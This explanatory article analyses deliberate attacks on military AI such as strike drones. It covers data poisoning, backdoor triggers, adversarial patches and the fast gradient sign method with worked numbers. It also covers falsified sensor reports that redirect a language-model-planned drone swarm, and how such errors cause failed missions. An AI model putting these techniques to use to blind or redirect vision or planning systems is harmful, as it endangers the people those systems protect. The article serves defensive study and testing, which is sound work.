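# Deliberate attacks on military AI systems and how they stop missions

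## What a deliberate failure of a military AI system is

A deliberate failure of a military AI system is one that an opponent causes by making the system's AI produce wrong output. Suppose a strike drone has to find supply trucks on a road far behind the front. Its software searches the camera image for trucks and steers the drone into one of them. The drivers, however, have covered their trucks with a printed pattern that an engineer computed to disrupt this kind of software. The software then fails to detect a truck in the middle of the picture, even though the drone's motor is running and its camera is clean.

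The pattern in the example is invented, but the drone is close to real. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports, citing analysts who spoke to the BBC, that Ukraine's Hornet drones fly towards a rough area, which can be more than 100 miles away, and then identify and track Russian vehicles on their own. Such a drone is an AI-enabled military system, which means a weapon, vehicle, sensor or planning tool with at least one critical part that depends on AI. The defender is the force that fields the AI system, even when that system is a weapon on its way to a target. The attacker is whoever tries to make the system fail, so the truck drivers in the example are the attackers, though ordinary usage would call them the defenders.

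### Intentional and unintentional failures

Machine learning systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, covers both kinds of failure. It defines an intentional failure as one caused by an active adversary who wants the system to misclassify something, reveal private training data or give away the underlying algorithm. In an unintentional failure, there is no adversary, and the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. The catalogue lists eleven intentional failure modes and six unintentional ones. The unintentional modes include distributional shift, where a system tested in one environment cannot cope with another, and common corruptions of the image, such as fog or noise. In one example, software agents that had learned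 in simulation to avoid lava failed to do so once researchers moved it slightly.

If a drone trained on summer footage misses a truck in snow, the failure is unintentional. The failure is deliberate if an attacker caused it, for example by putting a printed pattern on the truck to fool the drone. In both cases the drone doesn't report the truck, so an operator can't tell the cause from the output alone.

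The distinction still matters because the defender can measure the rate of accidental errors and plan around it. If a recognition system missed 5 trucks in every 100 during testing, for example, a planner could allow for that by sending a spare drone. But an opponent who worked out what those 5 trucks had in common could give all 100 the same feature, and the test result would then be nearly useless as a forecast. Much of the earlier research on robustness dealt with natural degradation, where conditions in use drift away from the training data, according to the page for *SABER*, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's programme for testing military AI systems by attacking them. That research helps with conditions such as snow, but it gives much weaker assurance against someone who searches for the worst case.

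Siva Kumar and colleagues also found that in seven of the eleven intentional failure modes, the attacker doesn't break a rule of access in the traditional technical sense. Someone who parks a patterned truck under a drone hasn't logged in to a system or stolen a password, so defences that look for intruders have no intrusion to detect.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current reference taxonomy, compiled for NIST, the US standards institute. The field had grown since the 2019 catalogue, which mentions more than 200 papers on adversarial attacks in two years. Vassilev and colleagues counted over 11,000 references from 2021 to July 2024. They exclude accidental flaws and sort attacks partly by the attacker's goal. An integrity violation makes the system produce the predictions the attacker wants. An availability breakdown keeps users from getting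 timely and reliable answers. A privacy compromise leaks information about the training data or the model. An integrity violation is the obvious worry for the drone over the road, but an availability breakdown also matters, because a correct answer is useless if it comes after the drone has passed the truck. A privacy compromise doesn't change the output, and its military value lies mostly in what the attacker can do next with the information.

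### How a trained model reaches an answer

Most of these models are discriminative, meaning they sort or label data, whereas generative models write text or make pictures. Engineers train such a model by giving an algorithm a large set of examples with the right answers attached. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model's answers match the given ones as closely as possible. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (Comiter, 2019) uses the example of a stop sign. The algorithm extracts the colours and shapes that go with stop signs from hundreds or thousands of pictures, and the finished system scans new pictures for those patterns. The Hornet's training examples were thousands of hours of footage of Russian equipment.

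Running the finished model on new data is called inference. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes a drone's AI as a computing system that compares camera images with examples loaded beforehand and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to fly at the target. This description is accurate enough for most purposes, but a neural network stores parameters that reflect regularities in the example images, not the images themselves. Some of these are regularities that no human would use to recognise a truck.

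A typical vision system draws a box around each candidate object and gives it a label and a confidence score, often between 0 and 1. The designers set a detection threshold, and the system reports only candidates whose score reaches it. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and an ordinary truck scores 0.85, so the system reports it. If a printed pattern lowers the score to 0.45, the system no longer reports the truck, even though "truck" may still be the model's best label for that part of the image. The attacker therefore only needs to push the score below the threshold, without making the system mistake the truck for something else. A score of 0.85 also does not necessarily mean that the model is right 85 times in 100, especially on images unlike those in its training set.

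The system can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a real object that the system misses, and a false positive is a report of an object that is not there or is not what it seems. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives. A defender who lowers it to 0.40 detects the patterned truck again, but also gets more false reports from sheds and haystacks that score 0.42. An attacker can cause false negatives by hiding trucks, or false positives by supplying things that score like trucks.

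Comiter compares these attacks with the inflatable tanks that the Allies set up before D-Day. German reconnaissance worked by matching shapes and markings in photographs, which painted balloons could reproduce. He notes that the balloons had to look like tanks to a person, whereas the marks that make a model fail can be slight and need not look like anything. He considers the weakness inherent in the algorithms and wrote in 2019 that it could not be fixed. Vassilev and colleagues reach a similar but more measured conclusion. They write that the widely used learning algorithms lack the kind of security proofs that cryptography often relies on, so engineers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work, and a new attack may undo them.

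### Where armed forces use such models

Most of the public detail comes from the war in Ukraine. Kakissis (2026) reported in October, in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, that both sides fly AI-powered drones. The best figures come from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that interviewed dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, and are reported in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. Automatic target recognition once worked at 300 metres and now works at about one kilometre in combat and up to two in the best conditions. Software that guides a small attack drone through the last stretch of its flight raises the hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%, so a task that took eight or nine drones often takes one or two.

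That last figure also gives a rough idea of what an attacker could gain. If the guidance fails and the drone falls back to the old rate, most of the improvement is lost. The drone may do even worse, since without a radio link no pilot can take over.

Ukrainian ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first three months of 2026, but unmanned vehicles don't necessarily use AI. In a December 2024 operation near Lyptsi that CSIS examined, people steered the robots by remote control. Public evidence suggests that forces are mainly still testing AI that drives vehicles across country by itself. AI for sorting intelligence is further along. The Ukrainian platform Griselda transcribes and analyses intercepted Russian communications, and its founder claims that it replaces 99% of the human work involved, though a founder's figure warrants caution. There is less evidence about the use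 of AI in planning. Костенко (2026), in *Для розпізнавання цілей та планування маршруту дронів росіяни використовують штучний інтелект*, reported that Russian forces use AI to recognise targets and plan drone routes, and that Ukraine uses it in automated gun turrets.

Sources disagree about how much these systems do alone. CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and engages targets independently. Teslova cites analysts who describe Hornets that go to an area and strike what the AI finds there, which sounds much like such a system. The accounts may differ partly because they date from different times and partly because they define independence differently, since a person still chooses the area. The answer matters to an attacker because a person who looks at the picture before the strike can notice a truck that the software has missed.

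### Attack vector, attack effect and the boundary with ordinary attacks

An attack vector is the route by which an attack reaches the AI: physical objects, crafted inputs, computer intrusion or radio emissions. An attack effect is the resulting change in the AI's output. Both terms come from DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), a call for researchers to join the programme. Different vectors can produce the same effect. For example, a drone can fail to detect a truck because of a pattern on the tarpaulin, because an intruder changed some of the model's parameters, or because somebody aimed radio energy or light at a sensor.

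DARPA counts an operation as an attack on AI only if it affects the target's AI, and gives the example of a driverless vehicle. An attacker who breaks into the vehicle's computer and alters the model or its sensor input, so that the vehicle steers wrongly, has attacked the AI. If the attacker instead takes control of the steering directly and leaves the AI components alone, that is an ordinary cyberattack, which the programme does not count. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), the programme manager's briefing to prospective bidders, also excludes conventional hacks and jamming operations that an attacker plans with AI, because they damage something other than the target's AI.

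Sources differ on whether an attack on the software around a model counts as an attack on the AI system. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), in answer to a prospective bidder, accepts tampering with the software environment in which the model runs as a valid attack effect. NIST leaves attacks on the platform under an AI system to traditional cybersecurity, while Siva Kumar and colleagues include the exploitation of ordinary software bugs among their eleven modes. DARPA's approach is the most useful of the three for a force that wants to know why its drones returned without finding anything, because it starts from the wrong output and includes any way of causing it.

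By the same test, jamming the radio link between a drone and its pilot is not an attack on AI, but it is a large part of the reason drones use AI. UNN describes electronic warfare as one of the main drivers of autonomy, because software can keep operating when the link or satellite navigation fails. A drone that no longer needs the link is less vulnerable to jamming but depends more on its own perception, which gives an opponent good reason to attack that perception instead.

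### Eight points of attack

Bastian's briefing follows the data through an example system, a drone with several sensors and a model that identifies targets from the air. It marks eight places where an attacker can act.

1. The attacker alters the surroundings in which the defender collects data, so that misleading scenes enter the training set.
2. The attacker manipulates a sensor directly.
3. The attacker corrupts the feed that carries sensor readings into the defender's data stores.
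4. An intruder enters the database and changes the stored training data.
5. An intruder or a dishonest supplier alters the model itself.
6. The attacker degrades the feed of live data on which the deployed model runs.
7. The attacker probes the model to extract information about it or to recreate its training data.
8. The attacker puts an adversarial patch, or the trigger for a backdoor, where the system will encounter it in operation.

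Most of the attack categories in the research literature fit onto this list. Staged scenes, altered databases and altered models are forms of poisoning, which corrupts the data or model during training so that the finished system misbehaves. An adversarial patch is a printed or painted pattern, computed from a model, that makes a vision system miss or misread what it has in view. It is an evasion attack, meaning that it changes the trained model's input but not the model itself. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control of both the training data and the data in use. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a street-sign classifier that mistook stop signs for speed limits only when a particular sticker was on the sign.

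No scheme of this kind separates attacks perfectly. In *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) object that NIST's categories overlap, with model poisoning listed under three codes, and they sort attacks by technique instead. DARPA's eight points have a practical advantage because each is a place that somebody is responsible for guarding.

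Some of these places are harder to reach than others. Parking a truck under a tarpaulin requires no access to the system, whereas changing a training database takes a break-in or an insider. Attacks also differ in how much the attacker needs to know about the model. White-box attacks assume full knowledge, and researchers study them largely to find out how bad the worst case is. Black-box attacks assume little or no knowledge, beyond perhaps the chance to submit inputs and record the answers. Vassilev and colleagues consider black-box attacks the most practical, and use "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the model's architecture but not its parameters.

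In war an attacker would probably combine attacks at several points. DARPA calls such a sequence an AI kill chain. For example, an intruder copies the model's parameters, an engineer uses the copy to compute a pattern, and a driver ties the printed sheet over a truck. Each step can fail. The sheet has to work at the drone's distance and viewing angle, in that day's light and weather, and on a sensor the engineer may never have examined. Vassilev and colleagues write that researchers have demonstrated attacks under real-world conditions, for example with stop signs and spectacles. Bastian told bidders in March 2025 that nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial AI attacks in operational settings. Both statements can be true, because a stop sign at a junction is far easier to control than a truck under a moving drone. DARPA therefore treats the published success rates as an upper bound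 and considers it an open question whether attacks in the field come close to them.

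## How a wrong output becomes a failed mission

A wrong output makes a mission fail only when it changes what the system does next in a way that defeats the mission's purpose. Suppose a truck is painted with a pattern meant to hide it from a drone's software. If the software misses the truck in one frame of video but detects it in the next, the drone still hits the truck. If the software makes the same error in every frame until the drone has flown past, the mission fails.

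### Errors and objectives

In ordinary computer security, an organisation hires penetration testers to break into its systems and report how they did it, and they usually count a stolen password or an altered file as success. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) argues that this standard overlooks attacks that work through the AI's behaviour and leave the computers untouched. It defines an AI system as penetrated if, under an explicit threat model, an attacker can feasibly induce behaviour that violates an operational objective. An operational objective is a mission-level outcome or constraint, such as destroying a supply truck on a certain road before dark. The threat model sets out what the attacker knows, can reach and can do.

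A test can then end in five ways. If the tarpaulin repeatedly makes drones miss the truck and fail to destroy it, the testers have confirmed a penetration. If this happens only in particular circumstances, such as low sun, the penetration is conditional. If the pattern lowers the truck's score but leaves it above the detection threshold, the drone still reports the truck, and the testers have found a susceptibility. If a drone misses a truck in snow, that is an ordinary model failure. If nothing goes wrong, the testers have learned only that the scenarios they tried didn't work.

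The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its worked example is an assistant that sorts computer-security alerts. Its most practical recommendation is that a system's owner define the objective before the test. A drone that misses the patterned truck and hits the plain one behind it has succeeded if the objective was to destroy any supply truck. With the same model outputs, it has failed if it was sent to destroy an air-defence radar that the patterned truck was carrying.

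### How much of an error gets through

Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that later parts of a system can neutralise a flawed output. The best measurement of this effect comes from a driving study, *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The researchers printed stop signs carrying published adversarial patterns, filmed them from the road at distances of 4 to 45 metres, and measured how often four object detectors detected them. They then fed these detection rates into a driving simulator with a full chain of tracking, planning and control. The most effective pattern had a 71% success rate against its detector, but none of the patterns made the simulated car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles an hour.

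The earlier patterns caused no violations because they hid the sign mainly when the car was too far away for a miss to matter. At 30 miles an hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the detectors still picked up the altered sign in 90% of frames, so the tracking software was reliably following the sign before the car had to brake. Wang and colleagues then designed patterns around the car's braking distance and the size at which the sign appears as the car approaches. The violation rate rose by around 70%, which presumably means 70 percentage points, since the earlier rate was zero.

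The 71% figure also shows that a detector-level success rate can mean little. It matches a plain average of the miss rates over nine bands of distance. By the same average, that detector missed an unaltered sign 66% of the time, because it detected nothing beyond 20 metres with or without a pattern. The result of zero violations also has a weakness, because the simulator dropped detections at random at the measured rate, which seems to treat each frame as independent. Real misses probably come in runs, and a long run at the wrong moment would make a car drive through without stopping.

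Later work supports this lesson. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) concludes that an attack's effect on a system depends on how the error propagates through it, and *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses the stop-sign result to argue for tests on real hardware. A military attacker faces a harder problem because the truck driver seldom knows where the drone will come from, whereas a car approaches a stop sign along a known lane at a predictable speed.

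### A missed target: the four-stage chain

A simple model of a strike has four stages. The drone must find an object on the road, identify it as a supply truck, track it as it moves, and strike it. Suppose, as an invented example, that each stage succeeds 90% of the time when the stage before it succeeded. The mission success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the objective, is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%.

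Now the drivers cover their vehicles with patterned tarpaulins, which halve the identification rate to 45%. The mission's success rate becomes 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 33%. Halving the rate at any other stage would have had the same effect, so an attacker can attack whichever stage is easiest to reach. Improving the other stages can't make up the loss, since even perfect finding, tracking and striking would raise the success rate to only 45%.

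The obvious response is to send more drones. If each drone has a 33% chance of hitting the truck and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of three succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.33)³, or 70%. Without the tarpaulin, three drones would have succeeded 96% of the time, and matching that now takes about eight. The operator therefore needs about five more drones per truck, which may make the tarpaulin worth printing.

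But the three drones probably run the same model, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. Identification could fall by half because the pattern works at random on half of all attempts, which gives the 70% success rate. Or the pattern might work every time in some conditions, say on half of all days, and never in others. All three drones would then fail on the days it works and succeed 96% of the time on the other days, for an overall rate of about 48%. If the same conditions also decide whether the other stages succeed, the three drones succeed or fail together, so the two extra drones add nothing and the rate stays at 33%. Testers can't distinguish these cases from a 45% identification rate alone, but the cases need different remedies. More drones help if failures are random, while shared failures call for a different model or sensor on some of the drones.

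Errors in one stage can also cause errors in another. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the US research organisation RAND, gives the example of an accident that involved no attacker. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, its software changed its classification of the woman and her bicycle at least six times, and each change erased the record of movement it needed to predict that she would cross the car's path. A pattern that makes a drone repeatedly change its label for a truck could erase the truck's movement history in the same way, if the drone has similar software. If the success rate for tracking in the example above fell from 90% to 60%, the overall success rate for one drone would fall from 33% to 22%.

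### A missed target: frame after frame

A drone's camera gives the software many chances to detect the same truck. Zhang and colleagues, who also flew a camera drone over a Jeep with printed patches, argue that this makes a moving vehicle hard to hide. If an attack succeeds on 99% of frames and the camera takes 30 frames a second, the software still detects the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average. They consider this enough for a clever algorithm to build an accurate track.

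The argument is strong for a surveillance drone that circles for several minutes, but much weaker for an attack drone that makes its final approach in 3 seconds. In that time the camera takes 90 frames, and the chance that the software misses the truck in all of them is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40%.

The calculation assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as Zhang and colleagues state in a note. That is doubtful, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show the same truck from almost the same angle in the same light. For comparison, the last column below gives figures under the opposite assumption, that all 30 frames within a second share one result.

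| Time in view | Frames | Hidden throughout, if frames are independent | Hidden throughout, if each second shares one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30 | 74% | 99% |
| 3 seconds | 90 | 40% | 97% |
| 10 seconds | 300 | 5% | 90% |
| 60 seconds | 1,800 | practically 0% | 55% |

A real pattern probably falls somewhere between the two columns, and the only way to find out where is to test it on video. The attack succeeds on 99% of frames in both columns, so a commander can't judge from that figure alone whether the truck is safe.

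A single detection may not be enough, because many tracking programs ignore an isolated report, which is often noise. If the drone needed two detections in its 3-second approach, the attack would succeed about 77% of the time even if the frames were independent. Correlation between frames makes it more likely that the drone misses the target in every frame. But when the pattern does fail, it fails for many frames in a row, which gives the tracker the repeated detections it needs.

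### Other ways to lose the mission

A drone can also strike the wrong target. For a single-use drone, this is usually worse than finding no target, because a drone that has found nothing may still search further along the road, while one that has hit a burnt-out wreck is gone. The wrong target may also be a bus or a friendly vehicle. According to *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), an attacker can disturb a tracker with one manipulated frame, after which its estimate of the target's position drifts further off. The frame arithmetic above therefore doesn't apply to every system, because a tracker carries errors forward from earlier frames, while a detector starts afresh with each one.

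Some attacks only waste time or fuel. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025), false satellite-navigation signals distorted simulated drones' perception of nearby obstacles. The drones mostly still completed their missions, but they took needless detours. The paper concludes that mission success alone is too coarse a measure of such an attack. For example, a drone that can fly for 30 minutes and has a planned flight of 24 can take a detour of up to 6 minutes and still complete its mission, but a longer detour brings it down short of the target. An attack that looks harmless in a test with full batteries may therefore cause a mission to fail when the drone is flying near the limit of its range, or when its target is a convoy that will have left the road by the time it arrives.

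When people check an AI's reports, an attacker can overload them with false alarms. Zhang and colleagues imagine a force that searches for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted signals. Its AI sifts the data, and human analysts confirm each positive report. Decoys that trigger false positives would occupy the analysts until the force had to ignore the AI. The number of decoys needed depends on how fast the analysts can clear each alert. Zhang and colleagues left this kind of deception for future work, but they note that it has a drawback for the attacker, because every decoy the analysts recognise becomes a training example for the next version of the model.

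Finally, the attack may destroy the vehicle. *ASGARD* (2026) describes attacks that alter the commands of a drone's learned flight controller, such as those for pitch, roll and thrust. In one comparison, the unprotected controller became unstable and the drone crashed, as did a drone with an earlier defence. With the new defence, drones under the strongest combined attack finished 67% of their missions and crashed in 10%. In the remaining 23% or so, the drones evidently failed without crashing and could perhaps fly again the next day, so a commander short of drones would want to know the crash rate as well as the completion rate.

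### Loss of trust

Commanders may also switch off a system if they no longer believe its reports. The attack then puts every drone in the unit out of action, including those that no adversarial pattern affected.

Whether it is a mistake to switch off an attacked system depends on how well the force can do without it. An attack that halved the 70–80% hit rate of Ukraine's software-guided drones would leave it at 35–40%, still at least about twice the rate without the software. Switching the software off in response would lower the hit rate further. But it may be the right choice if the attack makes drones strike the wrong vehicles, because hitting friendly troops or civilians can do more harm than missing several trucks.

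A defence against an attack can leave a mission worse off than no defence. In *Defense-in-Depth at the Perception-Reasoning Interface of LLM-Centric Agentic UAV Swarms*, Homaei, Emami and colleagues (2026) simulated drones that collect data from twenty ground sensors. A language model reads reports on the sensors and decides which ones the drones should visit, and an attacker falsifies the reports to redirect the drones. Without a defence, the drones flew exactly the attacker's plan in 6.6% of time steps. Detectors that rejected suspicious reports cut this to 0.1%. But each time the system rejected a report, it reused the last one it had accepted, so the model planned with old information. The drones lost 79% more data with one detector and 74% more with the other than under the same attack with no defence.

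In that simulation, the attacker lost control of the drones and still did more damage. Homaei and colleagues got a better result from a check that repaired the finished schedule if some sensors were getting too few visits, without trying to detect attacks. It reduced the damage from the attack by 37.5%. The experiment covers one simulated task, and a more sensible fallback might have avoided much of the loss. Still, it is a measured case in which distrust did more harm than the false data.

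How long a system stays switched off depends largely on how quickly the force diagnoses the problem. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a force can distribute a software correction within hours and train its personnel within weeks, but that the time it takes to notice an attack varies widely and depends partly on luck. Attacks that hide things are the hardest to notice because the system produces no report for anyone to question.

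In an essay for IEEE Spectrum, David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that the conditions that trigger these failures make little sense to people, so it is hard to predict when and where an attack will come. Even if a force could estimate that, it could not easily predict how the AI would respond. Both problems make the system's overall reliability hard to assess. Danks thinks a military cannot count on such attacks being rare, because its opponent has the time and ability to construct them and often controls the ground on which the system operates. In civilian life, one might hope that the effort required would keep them rare.

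If he is right, the mere possibility of an attack can do damage. To use invented numbers, suppose a commander thinks a road is equally likely to have trucks on it or to be empty, and sends a drone whose software misses 5% of trucks and raises no false alarms. If the drone reports an empty road, the chance that trucks are there is about 5%. If the commander also believes there is a 20% chance that the enemy has a pattern that hides trucks completely, the same report leaves a 19% chance of trucks. The report has lost much of its value even though nobody has attacked the drone and the enemy may not have such a pattern.

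Danks doesn't think attacks must be destabilising. People are largely immune to the tricks that defeat image classifiers, so a person supervising the system can often spot and correct the problem. He worries about intelligence and surveillance, where AI processes far more data than people could. A sensor with its own AI may discard the original image before anyone can check it, and even if the image is kept, there may be no time to look. His extreme case is surveillance that informs a decision about nuclear weapons, where a human decides but relies on information that an attacker may have distorted.

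The best counterargument comes from Zhang and colleagues, who conclude that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US military systems than academic research implies, because they are hard to carry out and cheaper tricks often work better. In the example above, a commander who had good reason to put the chance that a convoy is hidden by a pattern at 2% instead of 20% would be left with a 6% chance of trucks after an empty report, almost as low as before. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a force can put a credible upper limit on the threat. Danks's argument is strongest where nobody has done the tests needed to justify such a limit.

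### Weighing damage against time and cost

An attack that reliably ruins a mission may still be a poor choice if it takes months to prepare. DARPA's SABER programme, which will use the measure in its exercises, scores attacks with a formula for what it calls AI red team effectiveness:

R = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

The solicitation for Bastian's programme defines P, the damage term, as the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without the attack, so P runs from 1 (no effect) to 0 (complete failure). T is the time needed to generate and deliver the attack, and C is its cost, both scaled between 0 and 1. The three θ values weight the terms by their importance in a given operation and add up to 1. Smaller values of all three terms are better for the attacker, so a higher R means a more effective attack.

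Bastian's slides are less clear about P. They give it as N divided by B, where B is performance without an attack. One line defines N as performance under attack, but a table on the same slide gives N for the drone exercise as the mission failure rate. If an attack cuts the success rate from 80% to 20%, P is 0.25 by the first definition and 1.0 by the second, which would wrongly suggest that the attack had no effect. The first definition is the correct one because it agrees with the solicitation.

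The table scores two invented attacks under two sets of weights. In the strong, slow attack, a team steals a copy of the drone's model and spends weeks computing a pattern for it. In the weak, cheap attack, a driver prints a pattern from a published paper. Both sets of weights split whatever doesn't go to damage equally between time and cost.

| | P | T | C | R if θP = 0.5 | R if θP = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
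| Strong, slow attack | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.90 | 3.03 |
| Weak, cheap attack | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.50 | 1.72 |
| No attack | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.25 |

With these numbers, the cheap attack scores higher when damage carries 50% of the weight and the strong one scores higher at 80%, with the ranking changing at 60%. So the formula can't rank the attacks until somebody has decided how urgent the operation is and how much money it can spend. DARPA seems to intend this, as the solicitation describes the metric as a way to bring out a range of workable solutions and allows the weights to change between exercises.

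With a damage weight of 0.5, doing nothing scores higher than an attack that destroys 80% of the system's performance, because it takes no time or money (last row). The scores are therefore useful for comparing attacks that do appreciable damage, and the damage weight needs to be high enough that doing nothing doesn't outscore them.

The slides also call 1/R a proxy for operational security risk, which is hard to defend. 1/R is the weighted sum in the denominator of R, and it falls as attacks become more damaging, faster and cheaper. A system that anyone could disable in minutes would get a very low value despite its very high risk. R itself would rise with risk. The solicitation's definition of the metric does not mention this use of 1/R.

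P also depends on which performance the tester measures. In the four-stage example, the tarpaulin cut a single drone's success rate from 66% to 33%, so P is 0.5. For three independent drones, the same tarpaulin cut the rate from 96% to 70%, so P is 0.73. For three drones that fail together, the rate fell from 66% to 33%, so P is again 0.5.

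## Computed patterns that make camera systems miss or misread objects

The patterned tarpaulin in the earlier examples was imaginary, but researchers have computed and printed such patterns for about ten years. They use the mathematics of training to adjust the picture instead of the model. Unlike a crew that paints stripes on a truck by eye, the attacker uses a model to work out which changes will do the most damage.

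### The fast gradient sign method

During training, the algorithm rates each of the model's answers with a number called the loss, which is low when the model gives the right answer with a high score and high when it gives a wrong one. The algorithm then computes the gradient of the loss, which lists how fast the loss would change with a slight increase in each parameter alone. It adjusts all the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss.

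An attacker leaves the parameters alone and computes the gradient with respect to the input. The list then has one entry per pixel, which shows whether a slightly brighter pixel would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes each pixel in the direction that raises it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, reduced this to a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

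x′ = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL)

x is the original picture as a list of brightness values, x′ is the altered picture, L is the loss for the correct answer, and ∇ₓL is the gradient of L with respect to the picture. The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1 or −1, so every pixel changes by the same small amount, ε.

Suppose a truck detector receives only four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight, adds up the results and subtracts 1.0 to get z. It then turns z into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The attacker chooses ε = 0.1.

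| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Gradient of the loss | Altered brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.6 | −0.66 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.4 | +0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.4 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.3 | +0.66 | 0.4 |

For the original picture, z is 0.7 and the score is 0.67, so a detector with a threshold of 0.50 reports a truck. For the altered picture, z is −0.1 and the score is 0.475, so the detector reports nothing. The direction of the changes matters as much as their size. If the attacker had instead brightened all four pixels by 0.1, the score would have risen to 0.71.

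A change of 0.1 is easy to see, but real pictures have far more than four pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that in a linear model like this one, the attack shifts z by ε·m·n, where ε is the change to each input, m is the average size of the weights, and n is the number of inputs. Here that is 0.1 × 2 × 4, or 0.8. With 10,000 pixels and an average weight of 0.02, a change of 0.004 per pixel, about one step on the 255-step brightness scale of an ordinary digital image, produces the same shift.

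Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on a simple model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε at 0.25, people could still read the digits, but the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A stronger network that read all ten digits got 89.4% of the altered images wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so a high confidence score is not evidence that an image is unaltered.

They concluded that such attacks work because neural networks behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this explanation and found that networks were actually less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The dispute doesn't affect whether the method works, but it is a reason not to use the linear explanation to predict which models will resist attack.

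The attacker needs the model's parameters to compute the gradient, so this is a white-box attack. But the same altered picture often causes errors in several models with different designs, which researchers call transfer. An attacker can therefore compute the picture on a substitute model, and it may also work on the real target.

### From altered pixels to a printed patch

A truck driver can't use the fast gradient sign method against a drone. The method changes every pixel in the picture, including those showing the sky and the road, after the camera has turned light into numbers. The attacker would therefore need access to the drone's computer, and Zhang and colleagues note that an intruder with such access could launch more destructive attacks. Painting the changes on the truck would not help either, because a difference of one brightness step would disappear in the camera's noise.

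An adversarial patch solves this problem by changing a small area a lot instead of the whole picture a little. In the example with 10,000 pixels, a patch covering 100 of them shifts z by the same 0.8 if it changes each one by 0.4 instead of 0.004. The patch is usually a garish square that anyone checking the video will notice.

To compute a patch, the attacker pastes a random square into a picture, calculates the gradient for the pixels inside the square, changes them slightly, and repeats this with other pictures, often many thousands of times. The patch may still fail outdoors, where the camera records it at a different size and angle, in different light, and in colours altered by printing.

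Expectation over transformation, which Athalye and colleagues formalised, deals with this by averaging. At every step, the computer applies a random transformation to the patch before pasting it in. It might rotate the patch, shrink it, darken it or add noise. The attacker then looks for the patch δ that gives the truck the lowest average score S over all pictures x and transformations t:

δ* = argmin E[S(x, t(δ))]

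Suppose pattern A lowers a truck's score to 0.10 from directly overhead at noon but leaves it at 0.80 in three other conditions, while pattern B lowers it to 0.45 in all four. The average is 0.63 for A and 0.45 for B, so the method selects B, which stays below a threshold of 0.50 throughout. But a pattern with a low average can still fail in one condition. A pattern that scored 0.05 in three conditions and 0.90 in the fourth would average only 0.26, and the method would select it over B even though the drone would detect the truck whenever the fourth condition arose.

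Averaging a pattern over many conditions also makes it weaker. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) measured this in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, using simulated two-metre decals on vehicles viewed from above. Their main target was a model that outlines vehicles pixel by pixel. When they computed a separate decal for each picture, the model lost 47% of the vehicle's pixels outside the decal. A single decal that had to work for every vehicle, height and position removed only 6.5%, and 3.0% once it also had to be printable. A real truck needs the weaker, general kind, because its decal can't change with each frame of the drone's video.

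A camera captures less detail of a printed pattern from farther away. If each camera pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, a two-metre decal appears about 36 pixels wide, even if the designer computed it at 256 pixels wide. In the simulation, the success rate against the outlining model fell from 69% at heights of 19–30 metres to 18% at 30–40 metres and 4% at 50–63 metres. It also fell from 29% when the camera pointed almost straight down to zero when it was tilted more than 60 degrees from vertical. Lighting made much less difference. A printer's limited colours did not consistently make the decal less effective, and they made it more effective against some models.

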